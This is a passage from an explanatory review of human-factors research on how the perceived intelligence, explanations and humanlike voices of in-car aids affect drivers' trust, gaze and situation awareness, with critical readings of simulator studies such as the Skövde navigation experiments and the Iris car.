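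Many experiments combine the two designs, and researchers can easily claim too much from the recorded half. Petersen and colleagues chose which messages each driver heard on each trip, so they could show that the messages raised trust. They also argued that greater awareness raises trust, but merely announcing the stopped vehicle raised trust from 27.8 to 30.6 without a significant rise in the SART score. The drivers may have trusted the car more because it announced the vehicle in time, regardless of what they knew about the road.

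## The 2014 Skövde experiment on a car's apparent intelligence

Thill and colleagues asked drivers how intelligent their car seemed and recorded where those drivers looked. They studied perceived intelligence, which they called apparent intelligence, rather than trust or human likeness. They presented the results in March 2014 at a conference on situation awareness and decision support in San Antonio.

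Each participant drove a simulated car to a destination with the help of a navigation aid. More than one route led there, so drivers could follow the aid's advice or ignore it. Thill and colleagues varied the traffic and the type of aid to influence how drivers saw the system. The paper's abstract describes this design and two findings, but gives no number of participants, rating scale, full list of gaze areas or statistics. It supports the claim that groups of drivers differed, but no claim about the size or certainty of the difference.

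The drivers probably rated the car after the drive. In *Driver adherence to recommendations from support systems improves if the systems explain*, Thill, Riveiro and colleagues (2018) used a post-drive questionnaire that they described as similar to the 2014 one. The 2018 questionnaire covered trust, intelligence, ease of use and the three levels of situation awareness.

Unlike Karin and Olof in their Level 2 cars, the Skövde drivers had no driving automation to supervise. The task they could hand over was navigation. A navigation aid's mistake usually wastes a few minutes, whereas a mistake by a car that steers itself can cause a crash. If a wrong turn is 50 times as bad as the effort of reading a road sign, then by the rule *p* × *C* > *c*, reading the sign is worthwhile only if the driver believes the aid is wrong more than once in 50 turns. If Karin expects one wrong turn in 20 and Olof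 one in 200, she has reason to read the signs and he does not, though he still has to look around at junctions because he is driving.

### Side window or windscreen?

Drivers who rated the vehicle's intelligence high spent more time glancing out of the left door window than those who rated it low. Swedish cars have the steering wheel on the left, so this is normally the window beside the driver. Through it, the driver can see traffic coming from the left at junctions, and between junctions mostly the oncoming lane and what lies beyond it.

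The researchers later described this result differently. Thill and Riveiro (2019), in *Memento hominibus*, a short paper on how to evaluate machines that work with people, wrote that the perceived intelligence of a navigation aid "modulated" the time drivers spent looking through the front windscreen. The original result concerned the side window and the perceived intelligence of the vehicle, and "modulated" implies that the drivers' belief caused the change. In their 2018 paper, Thill and colleagues cited the same experiment as evidence that perceived intelligence affects system awareness, but a look out of the side window does not show what a driver knows about the aid.

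The 2014 wording is the better guide to what happened because the researchers wrote it to report this experiment, while the 2019 sentence is a passing example in an argument about something else. Both could still be correct, because any time added to the left window within a minute must be taken from elsewhere in that minute. The figures below are invented.

| Seconds per minute spent looking at | Driver with a low opinion of the car | High opinion, extra time taken from the display | High opinion, extra time taken from the windscreen |
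|---|---|---|---|
| Road through the windscreen | 48 | 48 | 45 |
| Surroundings through the left door window | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mirrors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Navigation display | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If the extra time came from the windscreen, perceived intelligence would be associated with looking more to the left and less ahead. But Thill and Riveiro do not give the direction of the windscreen difference, so a slip of memory is an equally good explanation.

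The effect on safety depends on what the driver looks at less. Looking at the display for three seconds less leaves three more seconds for looking outside. But a driver who looks away from the windscreen for three seconds at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres without looking ahead, and could miss a car braking in front.

### Did the belief come first?

Thill and colleagues chose the traffic and the aids, but the left-window finding compares drivers by their own ratings, so at least three causal explanations fit the finding.

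One possible explanation is that believing the aid was clever changed where drivers looked. They would stop hunting for road signs and working out the route, and look around instead. If so, drivers who start out with a high opinion of the aid should look around more from the first minutes, before they have seen how well it performs.

Looking around could also have changed drivers' opinion of the aid. Suppose the aid recommends turning right at a junction. Karin glances left, sees a long queue on the other road and concludes that the aid had accounted for it. Olof takes the same turn without looking left, so he misses the queue and is unimpressed by the aid. After the drive, Karin gives the higher rating and the eye tracker has recorded more time at her left window, but her opinion of the aid didn't cause the glance. Asking for ratings several times during the drive would help, because it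 would show that she glanced left before her rating rose.

Traffic could have affected both the intelligence ratings and how much drivers looked through the side window. Heavy traffic gives drivers more to watch, and it gives a navigation aid more chances to seem clever, since avoiding a queue is more impressive than choosing between two empty roads. To rule this out, a researcher would compare high and low ratings only among drivers who had the same traffic and the same aid.

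Mental load is harder to rule out. In *Cognitive Distraction Impairs Drivers’ Anticipatory Glances*, Biondi, Turrill and colleagues had people drive an instrumented car on real roads while doing other tasks, from listening to the radio to handling e-mail by voice. They found that mental distraction interfered with anticipatory glances, which drivers direct at places where a hazard might appear. A Skövde participant who struggled with the simulator's controls may have looked around less for the same reason, and may also have found the aid's advice another nuisance and rated the car lower.

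Measuring workload alone would not distinguish the two explanations, because both imply that drivers with a high opinion of the car have less to do. The spare-attention prediction is that a high opinion reduces workload, whereas a struggling participant thinks less of the car because of a high workload. A researcher could separate the two by measuring each driver's workload during a practice drive without the aid.

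The finding is good evidence that perceived intelligence and gaze can be correlated, but poor evidence that one causes the other, because the drivers probably gave their ratings after the drive.

### One window among several

The more gaze areas researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. Suppose they compare drivers with high and low opinions of the car on six areas: the windscreen, the left window, the right window, the mirrors, the dashboard and the navigation display. Suppose also that opinion has no effect on any of them. With the usual threshold of 0.05, each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly showing no difference. If the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

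1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. The six areas are an illustration, not a count from the Skövde paper.

The gaze areas are not fully independent. If drivers could look only at the windscreen or the left window, more time on one would always mean less on the other, so the two tests would be equivalent to one test with a 5% risk of a false positive. With six areas the overlap is partial, so the risk of at least one false positive is between 5% and 26%. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.008 for six areas. The abstract does not mention such a correction, though abstracts rarely do.

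Dividing drivers into those with high and low opinions of the car can add to the problem. On a seven-point scale, a researcher might compare ratings of 5 to 7 with ratings of 1 to 3, or split the drivers in half by rating. Trying both and reporting the clearer result would make a chance finding more likely. There is no sign that Thill and colleagues did this, but a reader needs to know how they divided the drivers before relying much on the difference.

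The finding is also a little odd because it concerns only one side window. Drivers with attention to spare should have looked more through the right window and in the mirrors as well, but neither appears in the abstract. The difference may arise because the driver's own window gives the widest side view and is the one that matters for traffic from the left. But that explanation is easy to think of afterwards, and a similar one could have been given if the finding had concerned the right window.

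In a new experiment, researchers could specify the left window in advance and would then need only one test. The 2018 follow-up could have provided that test, because the researchers again collected eye-tracking data, but they did not use those data in the paper.

### What a longer look is worth

Even if the difference is real, it is a difference in where drivers looked, not in what they understood. A longer look can be a sign of poorer understanding. Suppose Karin needs half a second to see that a cyclist approaching a junction is slowing down, while Olof needs a second and a half. A researcher who counted only seconds would give Olof the better score.

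Taken at face value, the left-window finding supports the spare-attention prediction. Drivers who thought highly of the car looked at their surroundings more, whereas generally complacent drivers should have looked at them no more than anyone else. The finding supports the prediction only for gaze at the surroundings, because both predictions allow for fewer checks on the system itself. The experiment was also not a demanding test of the complacency prediction, because drivers who steer for themselves can overlook an aid's mistakes without losing control of the car.

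### Reasons that drivers liked, including false ones

The other main finding was that participants preferred to know why the aid had chosen a direction, but were sensitive to how it presented the reason. Thill and colleagues added in 2018 that these drivers were more likely to follow advice that came with a justification, and that they said in interviews they appreciated knowing why. They did not like having to read the reason as text, which takes time that a driver approaching a junction needs for the traffic.

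This part of the experiment supports a causal claim better than the gaze finding does, because the researchers controlled whether the aid gave a reason but not what drivers thought of the car. It shows that explanations affected ratings and reliance, but not that drivers followed the advice because the explanation made the car seem more intelligent.

Thill and Riveiro wrote that drivers rated an aid more highly if it justified its recommendations, even when the information it gave was wrong. In their example, the aid gave lighter traffic as the reason for a route that actually had more traffic.

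A false reason of this kind can make drivers feel better informed while making them less aware. If Olof's aid recommends a road without giving a reason, he knows that he doesn't know why it chose that road. If it also gives the false reason that the road has less traffic, he feels that he understands the aid but has a false belief about both the aid and the road. Thill allowed for this possibility when he discussed the 2018 study in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Digital Driving Advice Can Help Motorists Go Green*. He said that people are more likely to follow a complex system's recommendations if they "have (or think they have)" an understanding of how it works.

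The meaning of the high ratings depends on whether the drivers noticed the error. Drivers who did not notice were over-trusting the aid, at least on that stretch of road. Others may have noticed the heavy traffic but still valued the aid for its explanations, or assumed that the other road was even worse.

That last assumption is hard to correct, because a driver travels on only one of the two roads. If an aid's stated reason is a red light ahead, the driver can check it within seconds. If the reason is lighter traffic than on another route, the driver would have to see both routes at about the same time to check this. Olof could therefore take the slower route to work for months, believing that the aid was helping him avoid worse traffic.

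## The 2018 Skövde experiment on systems that give reasons

Drivers in the 2014 experiment liked it when a navigation aid justified its directions. In 2018, Thill and colleagues published a larger simulator experiment that tested whether reasons also change what drivers do. They varied whether the car's aids gave reasons, and asked about perceived intelligence and trust in a questionnaire after the drive.

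The original plan seems to have been to vary perceived intelligence itself. In *Tilltron till systemets intelligens som ett verktyg för hållbara energieffektiva beteendeförändringar*, Nilsson describes a series of simulator studies that was probably the project behind the experiment. The studies would use displays designed to seem more or less intelligent, with the aim of showing that drivers save more fuel the more intelligent a system seems. A display that gives reasons may well seem more intelligent, but the paper on the experiment reports no intelligence ratings for the separate groups. Without that manipulation check, we can't rule out that the reasons worked without changing how intelligent the car seemed.

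### Ten minutes to Nusseboda

The 123 drivers came from the University of Skövde and neighbouring companies, and 75 of them were under 30. Each sat in a real Volvo S80 surrounded by screens and drove for about ten minutes to a fictional place called Nusseboda. The researchers told them only that the experiment was about future head-up displays, which show information in the driver's view through the windscreen. They did not mention navigation or fuel, because drivers might then have followed the advice just to be helpful.

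Two aids shared the display. The navigation aid showed which way to turn, and the eco-driving aid showed when to change gear or release the accelerator. The basic version of an aid showed only an icon. The version that gave reasons added a short text, such as "Avoid queue" or "Red traffic light", and then one to three stars for how quickly the driver had reacted. Because the stars came with the reasons, they may account for some of the differences between the two versions.

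| Navigation aid | Eco-driving aid | Drivers | Followed the navigation aid at the T-junction | Estimated fuel use (litres per 100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 20 | 70% | 5.66 |
| Basic | Basic | 19 | 74% | 5.35 |
| Basic | Gave reasons | 20 | 80% | 5.34 |
| Gave reasons | None | 22 | 100% | 5.41 |
| Gave reasons | Basic | 21 | 91% | 5.54 |
| Gave reasons | Gave reasons | 21 | 96% | 5.27 |

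At the T-junction, the road signs pointed one way to Nusseboda and the navigation aid pointed the other. About 75% of drivers (44 of 59) followed the basic aid, and over 95% (61 of 64) followed the aid that gave a reason. Thill and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, but if giving reasons had no effect, a gap this wide would occur in fewer than one in 200 such experiments.

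Three quarters of the drivers went against the signs even when the aid gave no reason. In interviews, these drivers said they did not know the road and believed there was a reason for the advice. That belief is close to perceived intelligence, because the driver assumes the aid has information that he or she lacks. Olof would probably have made the turn after seeing only the icon, while Karin might have needed to read about the queue first. Some drivers with the basic aid distrusted it because real navigation systems had failed them before.

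Other drivers admitted that they followed the aids more or less automatically because they were taking part in a study. The 75% might therefore be lower on a real road. This cannot explain the gap between the two versions, because it happened in all the groups.

The navigation aid also contradicted the signs at a roundabout, where 57 of the 59 drivers with the basic version followed it, as did 61 of the 64 who received a reason. Thill and colleagues suggest that this was because the signs stood only outside the roundabout, so a driver who had forgotten the sign had nothing to compare the advice with once inside. This is plausible, but the aid and the signs disagreed at only one roundabout and one T-junction, and the two differed in more than their signs. Giving reasons could also hardly have increased following at the roundabout, because 97% of drivers with the basic version already followed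 it.

### When following is right

At both places, the aid's route avoided a traffic jam or an accident, so every driver who followed it was right to do so. The experiment shows that reasons increase reliance, but it could not show whether they lead to over-trust, because no driver received bad advice with a convincing reason.

Suppose that the aid and the signs disagree at 100 junctions, and that one of them is right each time. Suppose also that drivers follow the aid at 75 junctions when it gives no reasons and at 95 when it does, whether or not it is right. If the aid is right at 80 of the junctions, reasons raise the expected number of correct turns from 65 to 77. If it is right at only 30, reasons lower that number from 40 to 32. Under these assumptions, reasons help only if the aid is right more than half the time.

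Reasons would be more useful if they helped drivers tell good advice from bad, which would improve what Lee and See call resolution. In Skövde the reasons sometimes could help, because drivers could see the traffic jam that the text mentioned, and being able to check it added to their trust. Thill and colleagues caution that getting drivers to follow advice as often as possible is not necessarily desirable, and that trust should match what the system can do. The reasons in their experiment concerned routes and gears. Later experiments studied reasons for a car's own steering and braking, which drivers may have only seconds to judge.

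### Less sure of the traffic, more alert to the animals

Thill and colleagues measured awareness by asking drivers about it in the questionnaire and in interviews with 46 of them. The clearest differences were between the drivers with the least information, who had a basic navigation aid and no eco-driving aid, and those with the most, whose navigation and eco-driving aids both gave reasons.

At level 1, perception, about 90% of the group with the least information said they had been fully aware of the traffic around them, compared with 55% of the group with the most information.

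The order was reversed for the animals the researchers had placed along the roadside. About 80% of the group with the most information said they had perceived the animals as a safety hazard, compared with 55% of the group with the least. Recognising an animal as a hazard belongs to level 2, comprehension, although the driver has to see it first. With about twenty drivers in each group, the difference is roughly five people, which could be chance. The difference in reported full awareness is less likely to be chance, though both differences come from comparing the two extremes of six groups.

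The evidence for level 3, projection, comes from the interviews. Several drivers said the texts about speed limits, red lights and traffic jams let them anticipate what they would have to do before they could see the event. Drivers also said the reasons helped them understand how the aids worked, which is system awareness.

The drop from 90% to 55% could mean that the extra information made drivers less aware. Reading takes attention, and drivers whose eco-driving aid gave reasons reported that it distracted them. Endsley and colleagues found that a higher workload can lower awareness, but Thill and colleagues did not examine workload.

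It could also be a gain. Drivers who know what is coming may not need to track everything around them, so they can concentrate on what matters, such as an animal near the road. Thill and colleagues suggest this interpretation, which resembles the spare-attention prediction. But in this experiment, the information itself could have freed drivers' attention, however intelligent they thought the car was.

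A third possibility is that both groups noticed the same amount, but the drivers with more information were more aware of what they had missed. A driver who reads about a red light before it comes into view learns that there are things ahead she has not seen, and she may then hesitate to call herself fully aware.

Some of the confident drivers may have been overconfident. Most participants, across all the groups, missed a truck that was waiting to join the main road. In the group with the least information, 90% claimed full awareness, so if more than half of that group missed the truck, at least 40% missed it while claiming full awareness. However, Thill and colleagues considered the truck to have no clear relevance to safety, so a driver could have missed it and still noticed everything important.

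With invented numbers, all three explanations produce the same answer to the question about full awareness.

| Invented example | Noticed, out of 10 things in the traffic | Hazards noticed, out of 3 among them | Report full awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least information | 7 | 2 | 90% |
| Most information, if awareness was lost | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| Most information, if attention went to what mattered | 5 | 3 | 55% |
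| Most information, if only self-knowledge improved | 7 | 2 | 55% |

Drivers' ratings of their own awareness fill only the last column. A SAGAT freeze could have filled the other two. The drivers' answers about the animals seem to support the row in which attention went to what mattered, but they gave those answers after the drive. Drivers who had recently read "Avoid traffic accident" may also have been more willing to call an animal a hazard, even if they noticed no more animals than the others did.

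The researchers' unused eye-tracking recordings could show whether drivers with more information looked less at the mirrors and the roadside. They would be less useful for telling whether a driver was reading or watching the road, because the text appeared in nearly the same direction as the road ahead. Thill and Riveiro (2015), in *Situation awareness in eco-driving*, had recommended head-up displays for fuel-saving advice so that drivers could take it in without it interfering with safety. A driver reading such a display still faces the road but may not notice what is happening on it.

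### The group that did not fit

The eco-driving aid mostly had the effect the researchers expected. Drivers with the aid spent more of the trip with their feet off the pedals, whether or not it gave reasons. They generally also changed up at lower engine speeds, and lower still if it gave reasons. One driver saw no need for the aid to explain that he should change up because the engine speed was high. The reasons may have worked partly as reminders, or the stars may have motivated drivers.

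The exception was the group whose navigation aid gave reasons but whose eco-driving aid did not. These 21 drivers changed up at higher engine speeds than drivers who had the same navigation aid and no eco-driving aid. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 115 to 323 revolutions per minute. They also had higher estimated fuel use than every other group except the one with the least information.

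Among drivers with a basic navigation aid, adding the basic eco-driving aid cut average fuel use from 5.66 to 5.35 litres per 100 kilometres. The Association for Psychological Science therefore overgeneralised when it reported that drivers with the basic eco-driving aid performed nearly the same as those with none.

Thill and colleagues tentatively suggest that drivers treated the two aids as one system and disregarded the advice that came without a reason. Drivers' answers about how intelligent the vehicle was seemed to reflect both aids together. Drivers also suggested that the navigation aid should warn them of red lights and speed limit changes, although those warnings were closer to the eco-driving aid's function.

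The word "disregarded" fits poorly with another result in the paper. Drivers in this group followed about 97% of the eco-driving aid's prompts, about the same share as drivers in the other groups. The measure was loose, since any matching action within three seconds counted, but drivers who ignored the aid should still have scored lower.

The drivers also did not treat the two aids entirely as one. About 75% of the group said the navigation aid had performed as they expected, but only 55% said so of the eco-driving aid. In the group with the opposite combination, the figures were 65% for the navigation aid and 80% for the eco-driving aid. It looks more as if the drivers compared the aids, so that one that gave no reasons seemed worse beside one that did. Yet the group with the opposite combination showed no matching drop in performance.

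Chance is another possible explanation. The group happened to include more young drivers and more people who had used eco-driving aids before, although Thill and colleagues found no consistent effect of background on the results. Its average fuel use may also depend on very few people. The researchers' statistical model divides drivers into an economical majority and a minority who used about 6.3 litres per 100 kilometres. The minority made up about a fifth of this group, or four or five drivers, and about a twentieth of the group with two basic aids, or one driver. Thill and colleagues say that more work is needed to verify the effect.

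### Can one clever function make another seem clever?

If drivers judge a car's intelligence as a whole, an impressive function could raise their opinion of a weaker one, but this is only a hypothesis. The Skövde cars had no automated steering for drivers to over-trust, and in the odd group the impressive navigation aid did not improve drivers' opinion of the eco-driving aid.

The risk is easiest to see in a partially automated car. Suppose Olof correctly believes that its steering fails once in 5,000 ten-second stretches. Under the rule *p* × *C* > *c*, with the values of *C* and *c* used earlier, he should check the steering every five seconds. Then the navigation aid reports a queue, he sees the queue, and he is impressed. He now assumes that the steering fails only once in 20,000 stretches, so he checks it every 20 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, he travels about 610 metres between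 checks instead of about 150, although he has learned nothing new about the steering.

The T-junction results are a weak test of whether credit given to one function spreads to another. If it does, drivers with a basic navigation aid should have been more likely to follow it when their eco-driving aid gave reasons. Of these drivers, 80% followed it, compared with 70% of those with no eco-driving aid, but in groups of twenty that is a difference of two drivers.

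Research on trust has looked at the same question, mostly by making one part of a system fail. Trust is called system-wide if a failure in one part changes people's trust in the others, and component-specific if it doesn't. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 120 people online to imagine a long trip in a hired car. Some were told that the low-fuel warning came on when the tank was almost full, and they also reported less trust in unrelated functions such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes. The experiment shows that distrust can spread, at least in ratings of an imaginary car, but credit may not spread the same way.

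Trust in one part of a system can rise because another part fails. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (2022), Lopez, Watkins and Pak had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through voice assistants. Everything worked at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time. Among students with a single assistant for all the rooms, trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100, while trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. Among students with a different voice for each room, only trust in the living-room lights changed significantly.

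The rise in the single-voice condition could reflect a comparison like the one Skövde drivers seem to have made between their two aids. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead have come to realise how reliable the other rooms were. The number of voices affected students' trust but not how often they used the automation.

People who have used a real car's functions seem to distinguish between them. *Driver trust in five driver assistance technologies following real-world use* reports that drivers trusted adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning more than active lane keeping. Honda's side-view assist averaged 1.23 for trust and its adaptive cruise control only 0.30, and most complaints about the cruise control concerned how it worked. If drivers had been judging the car as a whole, those two scores would have been closer.

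Experience may explain part of the difference between these findings. The Skövde drivers had ten minutes with their aids, and the students in the smart-home experiment had less than an hour. Lopez and colleagues note that three of the few studies that found component-specific trust lasted several days. If one function does make drivers trust another more, the risk is probably greatest in an unfamiliar car, before the driver has seen each function succeed and fail. To test this, researchers could give two groups of new drivers the same automated steering, add reasons to the navigation aid in only one group, and compare how often each group checks the steering.

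## Cars with a name, a voice and a personality

The aids in Skövde showed reasons as short texts on a display. A car can also speak, and its maker can give the voice a name, a gender and a manner. These features may make the car seem more intelligent without improving its steering. If the complacency prediction is right, drivers would then watch the road less. Experiments on such human traits have mostly measured trust, and only a few have also measured awareness.

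### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to an ordinary car, an automated car that controlled its own steering and speed, or the same automated car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. General Motors paid for part of the research.

After driving for about six minutes, participants rated from 0 to 10 how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen, and plan a route. Waytz and colleagues call the average of these ratings anthropomorphism, meaning crediting a machine with a humanlike mind. But the questions are closer to measuring perceived intelligence, and Waytz wrote in Slate (2014) that people readily grant such cars "humanlike intelligence".

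| Average for each group | Ordinary car | Automated car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust that drivers reported | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm during a collision | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

For trust, calm and blame, zero is the average score across all drivers. Drivers attributed significantly more mind to Iris than to the nameless automated car, and significantly more to the nameless car than to the ordinary one. Automation alone accounted for about 70% of the increase in attributed mind from the ordinary car to Iris.

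A car can therefore seem to have a mind without any added human features, as Olof's did when it slowed down for the van. Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, found the same among onlookers. They gave 49 people pictures and short descriptions of a car in traffic, either with or without a driver. On average, people rated the driverless car's behaviour about as intentional as the human driver's (4.42 and 4.32 on a seven-point scale), although they agreed less about the driverless car. At least four of the 23 people who saw the driverless car did not notice that it had no driver, which may have made the two averages more alike.

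Iris may have received extra credit because she announced what was about to happen, rather than because of her name and gender. In the nameless car, the experimenter read out a script that described the car's features and upcoming events. Iris spoke almost the same script. Drivers of both cars got the same information, but only Iris appeared to know what was coming, so drivers had good reason to rate her higher for anticipation. A car that announced events in a flat electronic tone might have received much of the same credit.

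### Calm in a collision

Participants then drove a second course, on which another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of the 100 drivers. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they measured how much each driver's heart rate rose and had 42 students rate from video how startled the driver looked. Drivers of Iris were clearly calmer than drivers of the nameless car.

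The evidence that Iris raised trust depends on this measure, because the trust drivers reported in the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two automated cars (*p* = 0.14). Calm may not reflect trust, though, because drivers of the nameless car reported far more trust than people who drove themselves but were no calmer when the other vehicle hit them. Iris's friendly voice may have soothed people without making them trust the car more.

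Drivers also blamed Iris and her makers less than they blamed the nameless car and its makers. This was reasonable, since the other vehicle had caused the accident. Their leniency would matter more if it extended to accidents the car caused, because they would then be slower to lower their trust after a mistake. Waytz and colleagues did not test such an accident.

The researchers also ran a statistical analysis in which the degree of mind that drivers attributed to the car accounted for the car's effect on trust. But the analysis included the ordinary car, so it relied partly on the large difference between driving and being driven. Drivers had answered the questions about the car's mind and most of those about trust in the same questionnaire, so a driver who was enjoying the ride could have given high marks for both.

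The only result related to monitoring is how long drivers looked away from the simulator, which was about ten seconds in six minutes in both automated cars. Waytz and colleagues call this a floor effect, meaning that people looked away so little that the measure had little room to show a difference. Six minutes is also well short of Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Iris made drivers less watchful.

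### Talking like a person

In *Enhancing trust in autonomous vehicles through intelligent user interfaces*, Ruijten, Terken and Chandramouli (2018) gave a simulated car humanlike conversation rather than a human appearance. They based its speech on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which tell speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than necessary. People rated this conversational interface and a graphical one on perceived intelligence, trust, anthropomorphism and likability.

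The conversational interface scored higher on all four ratings. It averaged 3.56 for perceived intelligence, against 3.03 for the graphical interface, and 4.46 for trust, against 3.70. All four gaps were between about half and two thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary. Because the ratings rose together by similar amounts, they may all reflect one general good impression. The experiment shows that conversation can make a car seem more intelligent, but not that drivers trusted the car for that reason.

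Ruijten and colleagues also varied how confident the interface seemed in its decisions. The confident version scored higher on all four ratings as well. Its reported average for perceived intelligence was 3.563, compared with 3.028 for the other version. These are the same averages, to three decimal places, as those reported for the two kinds of interface. The other three ratings show no such match, so one pair may be a copying error, and the size of at least one of the two effects on perceived intelligence is uncertain.

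Like the reasons in Skövde, a confident manner could lead to over-trust if the car stayed confident when it was wrong. Ruijten and colleagues measured ratings, not what people noticed on the road, so they could not show whether this happens.

A human figure does not always raise trust. In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Häuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues tested a humanlike chauffeur on the car's display and found no significant difference in trust from the baseline. A miniature view of the car's surroundings raised trust the most. People may care more about whether the system appears to detect what is around it than about whether it looks like a driver.

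### A robot beside the driver

Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, measured perceived intelligence and situation awareness. Forty-eight students drove a simulated Level 3 car beside a talking humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. During each drive, the robot announced five events and asked the driver to take over at three of them.

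Each student drove once with a reliable robot, whose statements were all correct, and once with an unreliable one, which got one detail in three wrong. For example, the unreliable robot said an obstacle was three miles ahead instead of a quarter of a mile, or announced rain instead of fog. The researchers used two models of robot and swapped their roles for half of the students, so that the effects of a robot's looks would not be mistaken for the effects of its reliability.

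Students rated the reliable robot as more intelligent, at 3.78 against 3.41 on the five-point Godspeed scale (*p* = 0.03). This was the only significant difference across the 24 scales used to compare the two robots, so it could be due to chance. But students also rated the reliable robot higher on competence, accuracy and trust based on ability, and those differences narrowly missed significance, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

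Students' awareness hardly differed between the two robots. Zieger and colleagues paused each drive twice and asked five open questions in the style of SAGAT. Students scored 65.54% with the reliable robot and 64.50% with the unreliable one (*p* = 0.72), and no single level of awareness showed a significant difference. Takeover time did not differ significantly either, averaging 3.52 seconds with both robots.

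This null result is evidence against a large effect of the robot's reliability. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 5 percentage points in awareness with the reliable robot to a gain of about 7. The result is much weaker evidence about perceived intelligence, because the two robots differed by only 0.37 points on that scale. In the earlier example, Karin's and Olof's ratings of their cars differed by 1.6 points, more than four times as much. If awareness fell in proportion to the difference in ratings, a loss of 5 percentage points between the robots would correspond to a loss of more than 20 between Karin and Olof. The experiment could not rule out a loss that large.

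Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out. False announcements could have made students less aware by misinforming them, while a robot that seemed less intelligent could have made them watch the road more closely. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary how intelligent the robot seemed without changing the accuracy of its announcements. They could also check whether the students who rated a robot highest had the lowest awareness scores, but Zieger and colleagues do not report that correlation.

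### Were the happy drivers happy?

Awareness did differ between three groups of 16 students whom Zieger and colleagues had tried to put in different moods. Before driving, the students wrote for twelve minutes about a happy memory, an angry memory or, in the neutral group, the previous day.

| Average for each group | Angry | Neutral | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 86.33% | 88.28% | 69.53% |
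| Comprehension | 67.97% | 64.84% | 40.23% |
| Projection | 61.72% | 60.16% | 46.09% |
| Overall awareness | 72.01% | 71.09% | 51.95% |
| Perceived intelligence of the robots (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.29 |

The happy group's overall awareness was about 20 percentage points lower than the other two groups'. Zieger and colleagues suggest that happiness broadens attention or leaves less of it for effortful thinking, so people miss important details.

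However, the writing task may not have made the happy group happier. Its average happiness rose only from 3.93 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, which was not significant, and the neutral group had started at 4.56. The angry group did become angrier, from 1.06 to 3.13, but was about as aware as the neutral group. Only the happy group differed in awareness, and its mood had not clearly changed. Nobody tested the students' awareness before the writing task, so the happy group may have included more people who were poor at this kind of test.

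The test could also have measured something other than awareness. One question asked what drivers could "see on the screen", which suggests that the picture stayed visible during the pause, whereas SAGAT normally blanks it. If it did, a student who gave short answers to open questions could score badly without having missed anything on the road.

The happy group also gave the robots the lowest ratings for intelligence, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08). Under the complacency prediction, the least aware group should have thought most highly of the robots. These results don't support that prediction, but three group averages are too few to count as evidence against it.

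### What the voice talks about

A voice's manner can affect drivers' awareness directly, without necessarily making the car seem more intelligent. Zieger and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dominant voice raised drivers' awareness when they drove themselves, while in a Level 3 car, a submissive voice raised both their awareness and their trust in the car.

The content of the speech probably matters more. In a 2015 experiment by Jeon, Walker and Gable, an agent improved angry drivers' awareness and driving by talking about the surroundings, for example by asking them to mention any restaurant they saw. Drivers have to look outside to answer, whatever they think of the agent.

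Assistants built on large language models can hold such conversations without a script. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), Cockram, Yu and colleagues tested one called Zoe, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, in a real Level 3 prototype on a closed track. Forty people each rode for about fifty minutes. Near the end, Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

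Cockram and colleagues concluded from sleepiness ratings, video and interviews that Zoe helped people stay alert, but people can be alert without being aware of the traffic. The comparison group had nobody to talk to, so the benefit may have come from conversation in general rather than from anything intelligent or humanlike about Zoe.

Some evidence on takeovers comes from an older kind of agent. Cockram and colleagues cite work by Mahajan and colleagues, who played recorded messages every three minutes during a half-hour simulated Level 3 drive. Drivers who heard the messages were less sleepy, and a follow-up study reported that they were 39% more likely to take over successfully. The messages included hazard alerts and general conversation, which could have helped drivers even if they thought the agent was stupid.

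Talking to an assistant also takes some of a driver's attention. For *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) had 32 people talk to Google's Gemini Live while driving on real roads. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes and tested how quickly the drivers responded to a signal. The conversations demanded about as much visual and mental attention as hands-free phone calls, and the mental load stayed stable over many turns. Two of the five researchers work for Google, which has an interest in the result. Neither this experiment nor the one with Zoe varied how intelligent the assistant seemed, so neither tests whether a cleverer-sounding assistant makes drivers less watchful.

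Drivers may not want a conversation when they are taking over control from the car, which is when awareness matters most. *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* describes simulator tests of dialogues meant to raise drivers' awareness by having them answer questions about the drive or repeat information. Of the interfaces they tried, drivers most readily accepted a simple countdown, which gave them no information about the road.

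### The assistant is not the driver

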